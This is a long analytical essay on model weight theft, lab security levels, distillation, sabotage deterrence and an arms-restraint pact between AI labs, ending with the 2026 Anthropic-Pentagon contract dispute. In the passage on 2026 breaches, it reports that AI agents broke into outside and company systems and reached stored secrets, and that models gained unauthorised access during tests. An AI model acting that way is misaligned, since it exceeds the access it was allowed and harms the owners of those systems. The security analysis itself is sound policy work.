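| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Moderate or untargeted efforts by professionals | Individual professional hackers, or capable groups on low-priority jobs |
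| SL3 | Attacks by crime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal hackers, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | Intelligence agencies that can mount more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

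To build the scale, RAND interviewed about 30 experts in AI, security and intelligence. It listed 38 ways to obtain model weights and estimated how feasible each was for each class of attacker. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

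A lab at a given security level can still lose its weights, because the levels describe the attacks a system is likely to stop. Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 64%.

In 2024, RAND thought that no lab could yet reach SL5, the top security level, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to write detailed requirements for that level, but labs would still have to build systems that meet them.

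### Where the labs stand

Thiergart, who helps lead a task force working towards SL5, estimated in May 2025 that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have begun on SL4 and some were much further behind. She was relying on her impression because labs do not publish their levels.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says it aims to protect weights against most attackers who do not work for states, including criminals and corporate spies. It does not claim that its defences would stop a capable state. A second employee must approve any access to the weights. Limits on how fast data can leave the network make copying several terabytes slower and easier to notice.

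Anthropic excludes three kinds of attackers from this goal: state programmes that specifically target it, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and insiders who have or can request access to systems that process weights. AI Lab Watch criticised an earlier version of the insider exclusion, arguing that it probably covers many employees. Many outside attackers could hack one of those employees and gain the same access. RAND's SL3 should stop insiders, so a lab that excludes these employees falls short of SL3 in that respect.

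Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August, kept states and sophisticated insiders out of scope. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of it, the company says that no developer of leading models can currently stop the most capable states. Anthropic expects protection to become harder for three reasons:

- Labs are adding computing power from many providers, some with weaker security than others.
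- AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are maturing.
- Labs are closing off other ways to use their models without safeguards, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

AI Lab Watch found the 2025 policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind little more ambitious. OpenAI did not say which attackers its "High" standard should stop, and the site's author thought it sounded like SL2 or slightly better. Google DeepMind recommended levels from about SL2 to about SL4, and reserved SL4 for AI that does AI research with hardly any human involvement. It added that its own adoption of these levels might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

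In February 2026, Anthropic also made some of its commitments depend on its rivals. Its earlier policy had required stricter safeguards, including some against weight theft, if a model crossed a certain level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now thinks some commitments make sense only if other labs match them, because otherwise it might fall behind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the new policy names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry. He objects that Anthropic should try to do at least what it thinks everyone should have to do.

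Strong security raises much the same problem as the pact. AI Lab Watch argues that SL5 would slow development, so a lab that adopted it alone would become less competitive. A lab also cannot easily prove to its rivals how secure it is, so each may suspect the others of skimping on security. A pact could require security measures, but the labs would need a way to check that everyone had taken them.

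For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society what AI security most needs. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first in importance. Protocols for auditing labs' security, which the field has yet to develop, came seventh. The paper also concludes that states pose threats no company can handle alone. Some of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to labs, a conflict of interest the paper discloses.

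### What is known to have leaked

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but warned that data centres may not withstand the strongest attackers.

RAND's 2024 report counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, which had both already shared the files with outsiders, so nobody needed to break in. As after a theft, the companies could not recall the files once others had copied them.

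Insiders have taken other valuable material. Thiergart describes a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design, although many people regard Google as a leader in security.

At least two breaches in 2026 exposed security weaknesses but were not confirmed thefts of weights. In April, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of hearing about it and that nobody took any weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, they could have kept using the model after Anthropic cut off their access.

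The intruders in the other breach were OpenAI's own AI agents. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and into OpenAI's systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets. Thiergart had already urged labs to treat their AI systems as a new type of insider.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and an outside company's misconfigured test environment had let them reach the internet. If criminals can use models with similar skills, they may become able to mount attacks that RAND's experts in 2024 expected only from states, which could make a lab less secure even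 if its defences stayed the same.

The lack of a confirmed theft is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because the public record would look much the same if states had already stolen the weights of several models. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years.

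### Losing a lead without a theft

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's outputs. It can get these outputs as an ordinary customer, without breaking into a data centre. But the copy is only an imitation, and the rival still needs chips and engineers to train it.

Anthropic treats distillation as a serious threat. According to ai.rud.is, it counts an attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to make a model measurably better at high-risk tasks such as coding, cyberattack or biology. To prevent this, Anthropic summarises its models' reasoning before customers see it. It also uses a smaller model to paraphrase much of the text its models write between uses of software tools.

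Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on the transcripts. The defences clearly reduced what those models learned about coding and cyberattack, but the results for biology were mixed. The company calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against attempts to get around them. In its September 2026 threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) mentions one case of illicit distillation involving its most capable classes of model.

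Distillation is less of a threat to a cyberweapon that a lab keeps for its own use than to a commercial model, whose outputs rivals can see by buying access. Thieves who want the cyberweapon still have to steal its weights or get help from an insider.

Stealing a model is pointless once its developer has published the weights, because anyone can download them. RAND notes that securing individual copies then no longer has any value. Stealing a secret model also becomes pointless once an open model can do everything the secret one can. If the best open models were six months behind the best secret ones, for instance, a stolen model would give its thief an advantage over other outsiders for only about six months.

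The blogger at ai.rud.is thinks that open models such as China's GLM 5.3 have already caught up with Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. He presents this as an opinion and gives no measurements. Even if he is right about general ability, open models may not match a model that a lab has trained specifically for attacks.

### Who might steal the weights?

A foreign state is the most capable thief. RAND's security levels and Anthropic's own statements both suggest that a leading cyber power could probably steal weights if it made this a priority. A state is also likely to have the chips and engineers to use them. It is unknown whether any state has tried, or whether one would risk exposing its best methods to get a model that might be out of date within months.

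Labs may also need to protect their weights from their own governments. RAND warns that this is much harder in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home. In such a country, even a lab that refused to build weapons might not be able to stop its government from taking the model.

Rival labs have the chips and staff to use stolen weights at once. Anthropic says it protects its weights against corporate espionage, but that protection is weaker if the spy is an employee with access. A rival might get much of what it wants with less legal risk by distilling a competitor's model or hiring its researchers.

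Current defences are best suited to stopping criminal groups, which would also find it hardest to use a stolen model on a large scale. But these groups could sell or publish the model, and a state or another lab could then run it. A disgruntled employee could also sell or publish a model, even without being able to run it.

The public evidence does not support a precise figure for the risk, but the chance that at least one lab loses its weights rises with the number of labs. If each of the four labs in the running example had a 2% chance of losing its weights in a given year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be about 8%. At 10% each, it would be about 34%. In practice the risks may be linked, because several labs can depend on the same suppliers. A successful thief also has good reason to keep quiet, so a lab could go on believing that it alone has a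 weapon long after somebody else has copied it.

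## Does the threat of weight theft encourage or discourage arming?

The threat of weight theft can discourage or encourage arming, depending on who does the stealing. A lab gains by breaking the pact only if its arms are better than those of the labs that respond. If the responders can steal its weapon, that advantage disappears and arming becomes less attractive. But theft can also arm somebody who never joined the pact, which gives the labs a reason to arm in self-defence.

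### When the other labs can steal the weapon

The four-lab example uses invented numbers. In it, three labs with a head start of 2.2 net 25.14 each by attacking the fourth, slightly more than the 25 each gets under the pact. If the fourth lab copies their weights, it can run the same weapon on its own chips. The head start then falls to 1, and each attacker nets only 18.75.

Let *q* be the chance that the responders copy the weights before the fight. Each attacker then expects 25.14(1 − *q*) + 18.75*q*. This is less than 25 if *q* is above about 2%. With a head start of 3, each attacker would net 27 without theft, so *q* has to be above about 24% to deter the attack. The table gives the chance of copying needed to deter blocs of each size.

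| Head start | One lab | Two labs | Three labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | None needed | None needed | 2% |
| 3 | None needed | 20% | 24% |
| 4 | 29% | 36% | 35% |
| 10 | 65% | 57% | 50% |
| Unlimited | 80% | 67% | 57% |

If the chance of copying is at least 80%, nobody gains by breaking the pact, however good the weapon. When the head start is very large, the lone lab is the hardest to deter because it would not have to share the prize.

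The table assumes that the winners of any fight share the prize peacefully and that a copy is as good as the original. If the responders steal an older version that only cuts the head start to 1.5, *q* must be above 5% to deter three labs with an initial head start of 2.2, and above 43% if the initial head start is 3. If a copy puts the responders level and also halves the cost of their arms, the thresholds are 1% and 13%. Whether the two sides learn of the theft before or after they buy their arms makes little difference. The attackers' beliefs about the likelihood of theft do matter, since a lab that overestimates its own security will arm anyway.

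A lab that breaks the pact by secretly building a military model has a strong incentive to protect its weights. The lab serves its commercial models to millions of customers from many data centres, but it could keep the military model on a few isolated machines. The weights that matter most to the pact may therefore be the least likely to be stolen.

The threat of copying also deters a lab that wants control more than one that wants a government contract, because control requires staying ahead of rivals, while a contractor is paid on delivery. The government might pay less for a weapon that others could copy, but a rival lab could hardly offer that same government a stolen model.

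### Would anybody build what everybody can steal?

The same reasoning leads some people to doubt that better security makes AI safer. If countries can keep their weights secret, the loser of a race to advanced AI can no longer catch up by stealing the winner's weights. That makes winning more valuable and losing worse, so each side has a stronger reason to race.

Jordan argues in *Hot Take* that each step towards making models impossible to steal makes racing more attractive. Jordan places the real world between two extremes. If anybody could steal any model, training one would bring no lasting profit or military advantage, and only a philanthropist who wanted everyone to have AGI would pay for it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate the rest, so everybody would have a huge incentive to race.

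He also acknowledges that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion, although his argument predicts that nobody would invest much in AGI while states can steal the results. One likely explanation is that a lab earns money from its customers before anyone steals the model, while a thief still needs chips and engineers and can't easily sell a stolen model openly. If commercial profit alone justifies building powerful models, weak security will not stop labs from building them. It can still discourage a lab from turning one into a weapon, since a weapon's value depends much more on rivals not having it.

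Jordan leaves the risk of misuse out of his argument and says the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about misuse. But a company that knew its models would leak might decide not to build dangerous abilities into them.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, use likely theft as an argument for restraint between states. They doubt that a small lead would let one country dominate the others, since dominance may require being many steps ahead. A competitor that can steal the leader's weights, and has the skill to use and improve them, can keep the gap from growing that large. Competitors can also imitate a model from its outputs or sabotage the leader's project. They do not treat these points as conclusive, since AI might improve defences enough to stop such attacks.

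They show the effect in a series of payoff tables. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. The dangers of a hurried race then reduce the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. Doubts about a decisive lead, including doubts caused by theft, reduce the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice, but their revised payoffs support restraint only weakly. If its rival holds back, a side gets 3 whether or not it races. If its rival races, the side gets 1 for racing and 0 for holding back. A side with any doubt about its rival therefore does better by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue separately that cooperation has further benefits, such as joint work on safety. If those benefits raised the payoff for mutual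 restraint from 3 to 4, a side would hold back if it were more than 50% sure that its rival would too.

### When the thief is outside the pact

So far the thief has been a lab the pact is meant to protect, but a foreign state or a criminal group could also use stolen weights against all four labs. Suppose an outsider has probability *r* of turning stolen weights into a weapon and taking half of what each unarmed lab has, while an armed lab loses nothing. Keeping the pact is then worth 25(1 − *r*/2) to each lab.

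With a head start of 2.2, each of two labs that arm together nets 23.6, so they break the pact if *r* is above about 11%. A lone lab nets 17.9 and breaks it if *r* is above about 57%. Three labs would already gain without any risk of theft. The thresholds change a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | One lab breaks the pact if *r* is above | Two labs | Three labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head start of 2.2, as above | 57% | 11% | 0% |
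| The outsider takes everything from unarmed labs | 28% | 5% | 0% |
| Arms prevent only half of the loss | 88% | 21% | 0% |
| Head start of 2 | 72% | 22% | 4% |
| No head start | Never | Never | 50% |

The fourth row matters most. At a head start of 2, a pact is safe against every bloc when there is no theft, but a 4% chance of an outside attack is enough to change that. If arms gave no protection, theft would shrink every payoff by the same proportion and leave the labs' choices unchanged.

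In this calculation, a lab can protect itself only by arming and fighting its former partners. The four labs might instead build a defence together. If full protection reduced each lab's payoff by less than about 1.4, two labs would have no reason to break away, no matter how likely theft was. The pact would have to permit this work, and the labs would have to be able to distinguish it from preparation for an attack.

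### What is there to steal?

If all four labs keep the pact, none of them has a military model for a thief to steal, so an outsider can threaten them only by adapting a general model. The calculation above assumes that outsiders can do this.

Suppose an outsider can become dangerous only by stealing a weapon that a lab has built. With chance *r*, the outsider takes half of everything from armed and unarmed labs alike. The threat of theft then discourages arming, because the weapon a lab builds may be turned on it. A chance of about 1% deters three labs from arming when the head start is 2.2, and a chance of about 15% deters them when it is 3.

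Whether theft by outsiders supports or undermines the pact therefore depends on how much work it takes to turn a general model into a weapon. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, yet Anthropic withheld it from the public because of its skill at finding security flaws, so the conversion may take little work. If so, a ban on military work does little to reduce the danger from outsiders, and the labs would have to protect their general models as carefully as weapons.

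### Stealing instead of building

Theft can also reduce a pact member's cost of arming. In the contest formula, halving the cost of a lab's arms improves its payoff as much as doubling their effectiveness. A lab acting alone, and otherwise equal to its rivals, gains by breaking the pact if theft saves it more than two thirds of the cost of arming. For three labs acting together, a saving of 54% is enough.

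Labs that rely on theft would need something worth stealing, such as a weapon from a government project or a better general model from a rival. Stealing a model also leaves fewer signs that a lab has broken the agreement. Inspectors might notice a large training run, but a lab that copies a finished model does not need one.

However, if every lab expects to steal the weapon once it exists, none wants to pay to build it first. This can preserve the pact for a while, but the protection ends once someone builds the weapon, because it may then spread quickly to every lab.

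### Striking before the lead is gone

A lab that expects to lose its advantage may use it while it can. But suppose a lone lab's head start is growing, from 3.5 now to 4.5 in a year. It nets 29.0 if it attacks now and 36 if it attacks in a year. If a payoff next year counts for 90% of the same payoff today, waiting is worth 32.4, so the lab waits. That gives its rivals a year to discover the plan, catch up or offer a better deal.

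Let *q* be the chance that rivals copy the lab's weights during the year. If they do, the lab keeps the pact and gets 25, so waiting is worth 32.4 − 9.9*q*. If *q* is above about 34%, the lab attacks at once. The threat of theft might have deterred the lab if rivals could copy the weapon during the fight, but when copying takes them a year, the threat only makes the lab attack sooner.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a similar danger among states. Copying a model's weights leaves little visible evidence, and the first country to use AGI weapons might gain an irreversible advantage. Together, these conditions create what the paper calls a "digital first-strike incentive", which existing treaties do not address. Its example comes from the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a foreign power obtains a model's weights and the leak sets off a sprint to copy and scale the system.

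Aschenbrenner's greatest fear in *Situational Awareness* is that a model will be stolen just as AI becomes able to automate AI research. China could use the stolen model to start its own rapid series of improvements, even if it had been far behind. The United States would lose the time it had meant to spend on safety, and both countries would have to hurry. He thinks a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, while one or two months would leave none.

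Aschenbrenner's argument is the best reply to Jordan's claim that weak security discourages racing. Jordan's argument is about the decision to start a race, which the likelihood of theft may make less attractive. But if somebody starts anyway and the model is stolen, two sides have it instead of one, and neither can wait without fearing that the other will use it.

The side that is behind may at least have less reason to attack its rival's project if it expects to be able to steal the result. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks whether deliberately preserving a balance of AI capabilities between countries might reduce the risk of preventive war with fewer drawbacks than other approaches. Weak security crudely preserves such a balance by narrowing the gap without an agreement.

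### Spies as inspectors

Anyone who can break into a lab's network to copy its weights can probably also find out what the lab is building. In the repeated version of the four-lab example, where secretly breaking the agreement gains a lab 40 per period until the others respond, an 8.9% chance of discovery per period is enough to deter cheating. Either a rival's spies or official inspectors could make the discovery.

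Better security makes spies less likely to discover a breach of the pact. Suppose stronger defences cut their chance of finding one from 10% to 5% per period. The pact would hold at 10%, but at 5% it would fail unless inspectors had a separate chance of at least 4.1% per period of finding the breach. A lab could therefore weaken the pact by improving its security, even if it had no intention of arming.

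Weak security may already let states monitor rivals' AI projects. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the United States probably can't stop China from tracking technical progress inside American AI projects. If so, China need not assume the worst about them. A state that can't see inside a rival's project may think it is probably far behind and speed up to be safe, even when the two are level.

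Spies are also poor inspectors for other reasons. A lab that discovered a breach by breaking into a rival's network would have to admit a crime to report it, and would lose its access. It might prefer to say nothing and arm in secret, which would end the pact without any accusation. Spies also learn much more than whether a rival is complying, and details of how close the race is can increase the temptation to cheat. Even information about compliance can do harm, since Fudenberg and Koh found that a modest improvement in monitoring can make stopping less likely.

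### When better locks look like a threat

A sudden investment in security can alarm other labs. A lab about to build a weapon will want to hide it, so rivals may see new isolated data centres and strict limits on staff as preparation to arm.

For example, in the trust dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, a lab keeps the pact if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will. Suppose it is 75% sure, and that every lab planning to arm would upgrade its security first, while only a quarter of labs planning to keep the pact would do so. When the lab sees its rival upgrade, its confidence should fall to about 43%, so it arms, even though the rival may have upgraded only to keep out criminals.

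If more than a third of honest labs would upgrade their security, the lab's confidence would stay above 50%. If all of them would, the lab would learn nothing from an upgrade. The alarm comes from one lab doing something unusual, so the labs can avoid it by agreeing on a security standard and adopting it together.

A common standard would also remove the competitive reason for neglecting security. Aschenbrenner calls this neglect a tragedy of the commons. Security measures that slow research by 10% could put a single lab at a disadvantage, but he argues that a country is far better off if all its labs accept the delay than if a foreign power steals everything. He adds that starting early would slow progress less than a last-minute crackdown, in which a government would impose extreme measures on labs that had not prepared.

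### Disabling a rival's model

A rival that gets into a lab's network might damage the model instead of copying it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases a theory of deterrence between states on this possibility. It argues that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance, and that each would threaten to sabotage any project it saw as a danger to its survival. The paper calls the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

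Sabotage would deter the labs in the example more strongly than theft, because it leaves the attackers behind, while copying their weapon only puts both sides level. If the responders can disable a bloc's weapon completely, a 7% chance of success is enough to deter three labs with a head start of 3, compared with 24% if the responders can only copy the weapon.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a stable regime based on this threat requires each side to have enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them, and that states could increase both. Sabotage could range from cyberattacks and poisoning a model to destroying data centres or the supply of chips. In the best case, the threat alone makes countries police themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) says that proposals to stop dangerous projects by force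 also assume that some stage of AI progress is both visible and early enough that stopping a project there would prevent smarter-than-human AI.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal acknowledges. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is sceptical of the whole idea. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that states would be drawn to sabotage anyway, and that stabilising measures could turn this impulse into a system of deterrence.

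Better security creates a problem for MAIM. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a well-protected project may become immune to hacking and covert sabotage, which would leave missiles as the only way to stop it. A state might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training its most advanced model there. They also observe that even countries at war have carried out few cyberattacks with very large effects, so the milder threats may be weaker than they look. They expect sabotage to only delay AI, because better algorithms will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary.

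MAIM would be hard to apply to labs instead of states. A company can't lawfully attack a competitor's data centre, so the labs that kept the pact would need a government to act for them. If that government had ordered the weapon from the lab that broke the pact, it would protect that lab.

### Should labs lock their weights away?

Aschenbrenner and *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, agree that states can steal the labs' weights but reach opposite conclusions. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to protect its lead before somebody steals it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone can secure a lead large enough to be worth a race, and they think the theft problem is very unlikely to be fixed within a few months.

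His plan includes data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, security clearances for researchers, secure rooms for all research and constant testing by the National Security Agency. He also wants labs to protect their research ideas, which he thinks could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He reports a security expert's view that even if a private company made an all-out effort to protect its AGI weights, China could probably still steal them if that were its top priority. The expert thought that getting the chance of theft below 10% would more or less require a government project.

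That remedy suits an arms pact poorly because it would keep foreign states out by placing the labs under the institution most likely to ask them for weapons. It would also preserve the winner's lead, and a secure lead makes arming worthwhile. Aschenbrenner accepts this because he wants the United States to win, but a pact depends on no member being able to win.

The four-lab example shows how the two kinds of theft trade off. Suppose that both kinds are possible, that outsiders can adapt a general model, and that three labs have a head start of 2.2. The pact holds if

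6.39*q* > 0.14 + 12.5*r*.

The chance that the responders copy the weapon (*q*) must therefore be at least about twice the chance of a successful attack by an outsider (*r*), plus two percentage points. A security measure helps the pact if it lowers *r* by more than about half the amount it lowers *q*.

Partial security can be worse for the pact than either weak or strong security. If *q* is 30% and *r* is 10%, the pact holds. Suppose the labs then add defences that stop most corporate spies but few foreign states, so that *q* falls to 10% and *r* only to 8%. The pact now fails. If later defences also stop most states and *r* falls to 2%, the pact holds again. Labs can usually stop corporate spies long before they can stop a major intelligence agency, so they may well pass through the dangerous middle stage.

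Measures aimed only at outsiders avoid that stage. The priorities that Gekker and colleagues collected include a public commitment by the United States to respond to the theft of model weights, for instance with economic sanctions. The full policy would be detailed and mostly secret, while the public version would be short and deliberately less specific. If this commitment deterred theft, it would lower *r* without hiding anything from the other labs, and no lab would have to build defences that look like preparation for an attack. It would do little to deter thieves who expect to remain undiscovered or criminals whom sanctions can't reach.

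Labs can also use inspections to learn what they would have learned by spying. If inspectors can detect a breach as quickly as spies could, the pact no longer needs weak security to expose breaches. Stronger security would still remove the deterrent effect of copying, which matters most when one lab or bloc is far ahead. At a head start of 2 or less, the pact doesn't need that deterrent, and protection against outsiders can only help it.

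The effect of weight theft also depends on who belongs to the pact. If only American labs belong, a Chinese lab that steals weights gives them a reason to arm. If that lab joined the pact and kept to it, its ability to copy a weapon would help deter the other members from building one.

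## What happened when governments and rivals tested labs' restraint?

The discussion so far has covered only labs and thieves. Governments can buy what a lab makes, compel it to sell, punish it for refusing, or seize its models, so a pact that every lab would keep if left alone may fail as soon as a government makes an offer.

### One willing supplier

Suppose a state offers each lab a contract worth *R* for military work and imposes a penalty *P* on any lab that refuses. Accepting also harms the lab by an amount *s*, through resignations, lost customers and its leaders' objections. A lab gets *R* − *s* if it accepts and −*P* if it refuses, so it refuses only if *s* ≥ *R* + *P*. Raising the penalty therefore has the same effect on a lab's choice as raising the contract's value by the same amount, and it may be less expensive for the state.

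The state often doesn't need the most reluctant labs. If accepting would cost four labs 10, 20, 30 and 40, a contract worth 12 attracts the first lab without any penalty, and the state gets its weapon. (These numbers are invented, like those in the running example.) The more labs there are, the easier it is to find one that will accept. If each lab independently has an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refuse is 41% with four labs and 17% with eight.

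A lab may care whether the weapon exists as well as whether it took part. Suppose a lab values the contract at 15, the harm of taking part at 5, and the harm of the weapon existing, whoever builds it, at 20. If the lab is certain that the others will refuse, accepting would add 25 in harm, so it refuses. If it is certain that another lab will accept, the weapon will exist either way and accepting adds only 5 in harm, so it takes the contract.

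This is a trust dilemma. The lab refuses if it is at least 50% sure that all its rivals will refuse. With three rivals, each must be about 79% likely to do so. A penalty of 5 raises the confidence the lab needs to 75%. With any penalty above 10, the lab accepts even if it knows that all its rivals will refuse.

A pact could make labs more confident in one another, and it could threaten any lab that accepts a government's offer to arm. In the four-lab contest, a lab that arms alone with a head start of 2.2 nets 17.9, compared with 25 under the pact. Even if the lab has no objection to the work, the state must therefore add more than 7.1 in payments and penalties to persuade it. But the threat works only if the other labs arm in response, and they can hardly do that against a company that a government protects.

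The model assumes that one lab's product is as good as another's. If the willing lab's product is much worse, the state has to keep bargaining with the reluctant labs, and their refusal matters more.

### A deadline in February

The closest real case began in July 2025, when the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's policy for this work permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

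These two prohibitions became known as Anthropic's red lines. They are much narrower than a promise not to arm, which would also have ruled out the offensive cyber operations.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Tale of Three Contracts* calls this contract language highly unusual. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two red lines. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services, so the other labs would face the same demand.

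At least one rival, xAI, had few objections. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reports that it had already accepted "all lawful use" at any level of classification. xAI also bid in the Pentagon's contest for autonomous drone software. The only other leading lab to bid was OpenAI, and only to translate voice commands into digital instructions. In the customer model, xAI has the lowest *s*. Punishing one lab in public raises the penalty the others expect, and one of Axios' sources acknowledged that the fight with Anthropic helped set the tone for talks with the other labs.

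Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, the department would label the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with anyone affiliated with the department. Hegseth warned that he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions.

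Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other Claude as essential to it. They were consistent as bargaining tactics, though, because both gave Anthropic more to lose by refusing.

He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, but he objected to fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that current AI was too unreliable to control them and the necessary safeguards did not yet exist. He accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence. His objection to them, and the restraint that depends on it, will weaken as models become more reliable.

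That evening, OpenAI's Sam Altman told his staff in a memo that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines and that the dispute now concerned the whole industry. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* noted that if other leading firms followed, the Pentagon would find it much harder to replace Claude. Employees of OpenAI and Google signed a letter urging their own companies to resist. But Altman also wrote that OpenAI would seek a deal covering classified systems. In the trust dilemma above, his memo gave Anthropic mixed evidence about whether its rival would refuse.

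The deadline passed the next day. At 3:47 p.m., President Trump announced that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments such as Hegseth's would have six months to phase it out. At 5:14 p.m., Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" to the company's models for every lawful purpose, in a post reproduced in Anthropic's court petition (2026). OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

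The department formally notified Anthropic of the supply chain label on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the company would challenge the label in court but keep supplying its models at nominal cost during the changeover. On 9 March, Anthropic filed two lawsuits, one in California and one in Washington, because the department had used two different laws.

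### Did OpenAI undercut Anthropic?

On the simplest reading, OpenAI took the contract Anthropic had turned down, one day after declaring the same principles. OpenAI disputes this in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), saying that the contract protects Anthropic's two red lines and a third, against using AI for high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI also says it asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, to try to resolve matters with Anthropic, and not to label Anthropic a supply chain risk.

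The two companies' limits differ both in their wording and in how anyone could enforce them:

| | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | AI may not independently direct such weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
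| Checks on use | The contract alone | OpenAI runs safeguards in the cloud and has security-cleared staff involved |

OpenAI's written limit on weapons is weaker. Its contract permits "all lawful purposes" and restricts weapons use only where some other rule already requires human control. In a July letter to Hegseth, US Senator Warren (2026) notes that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. A department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can rewrite its own directives. OpenAI answers that its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limits.

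OpenAI, however, may be better able to check how its models are used. The California court treated it as undisputed that Anthropic had no technological means of enforcing its limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The version of Claude built for national security scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not access the scores or intervene. OpenAI says its models will run only in data centres, where it can update its safeguards and verify that nobody crosses the red lines. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. The data-centre restriction rules out some designs, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a connected weapon. Preventing that would depend largely on whether OpenAI's safeguards and staff detected it and acted.

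The surveillance clause shows that the terms were still negotiable. On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added the ban on using purchased personal data. Four days earlier, Amodei had singled out the use of such data as a gap in the law. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. Accepting the department's general formula, which Anthropic had refused, may have won OpenAI a limit that Anthropic had failed to get. Anthropic's refusal may also have made the Pentagon more eager to reach a deal with another lab.

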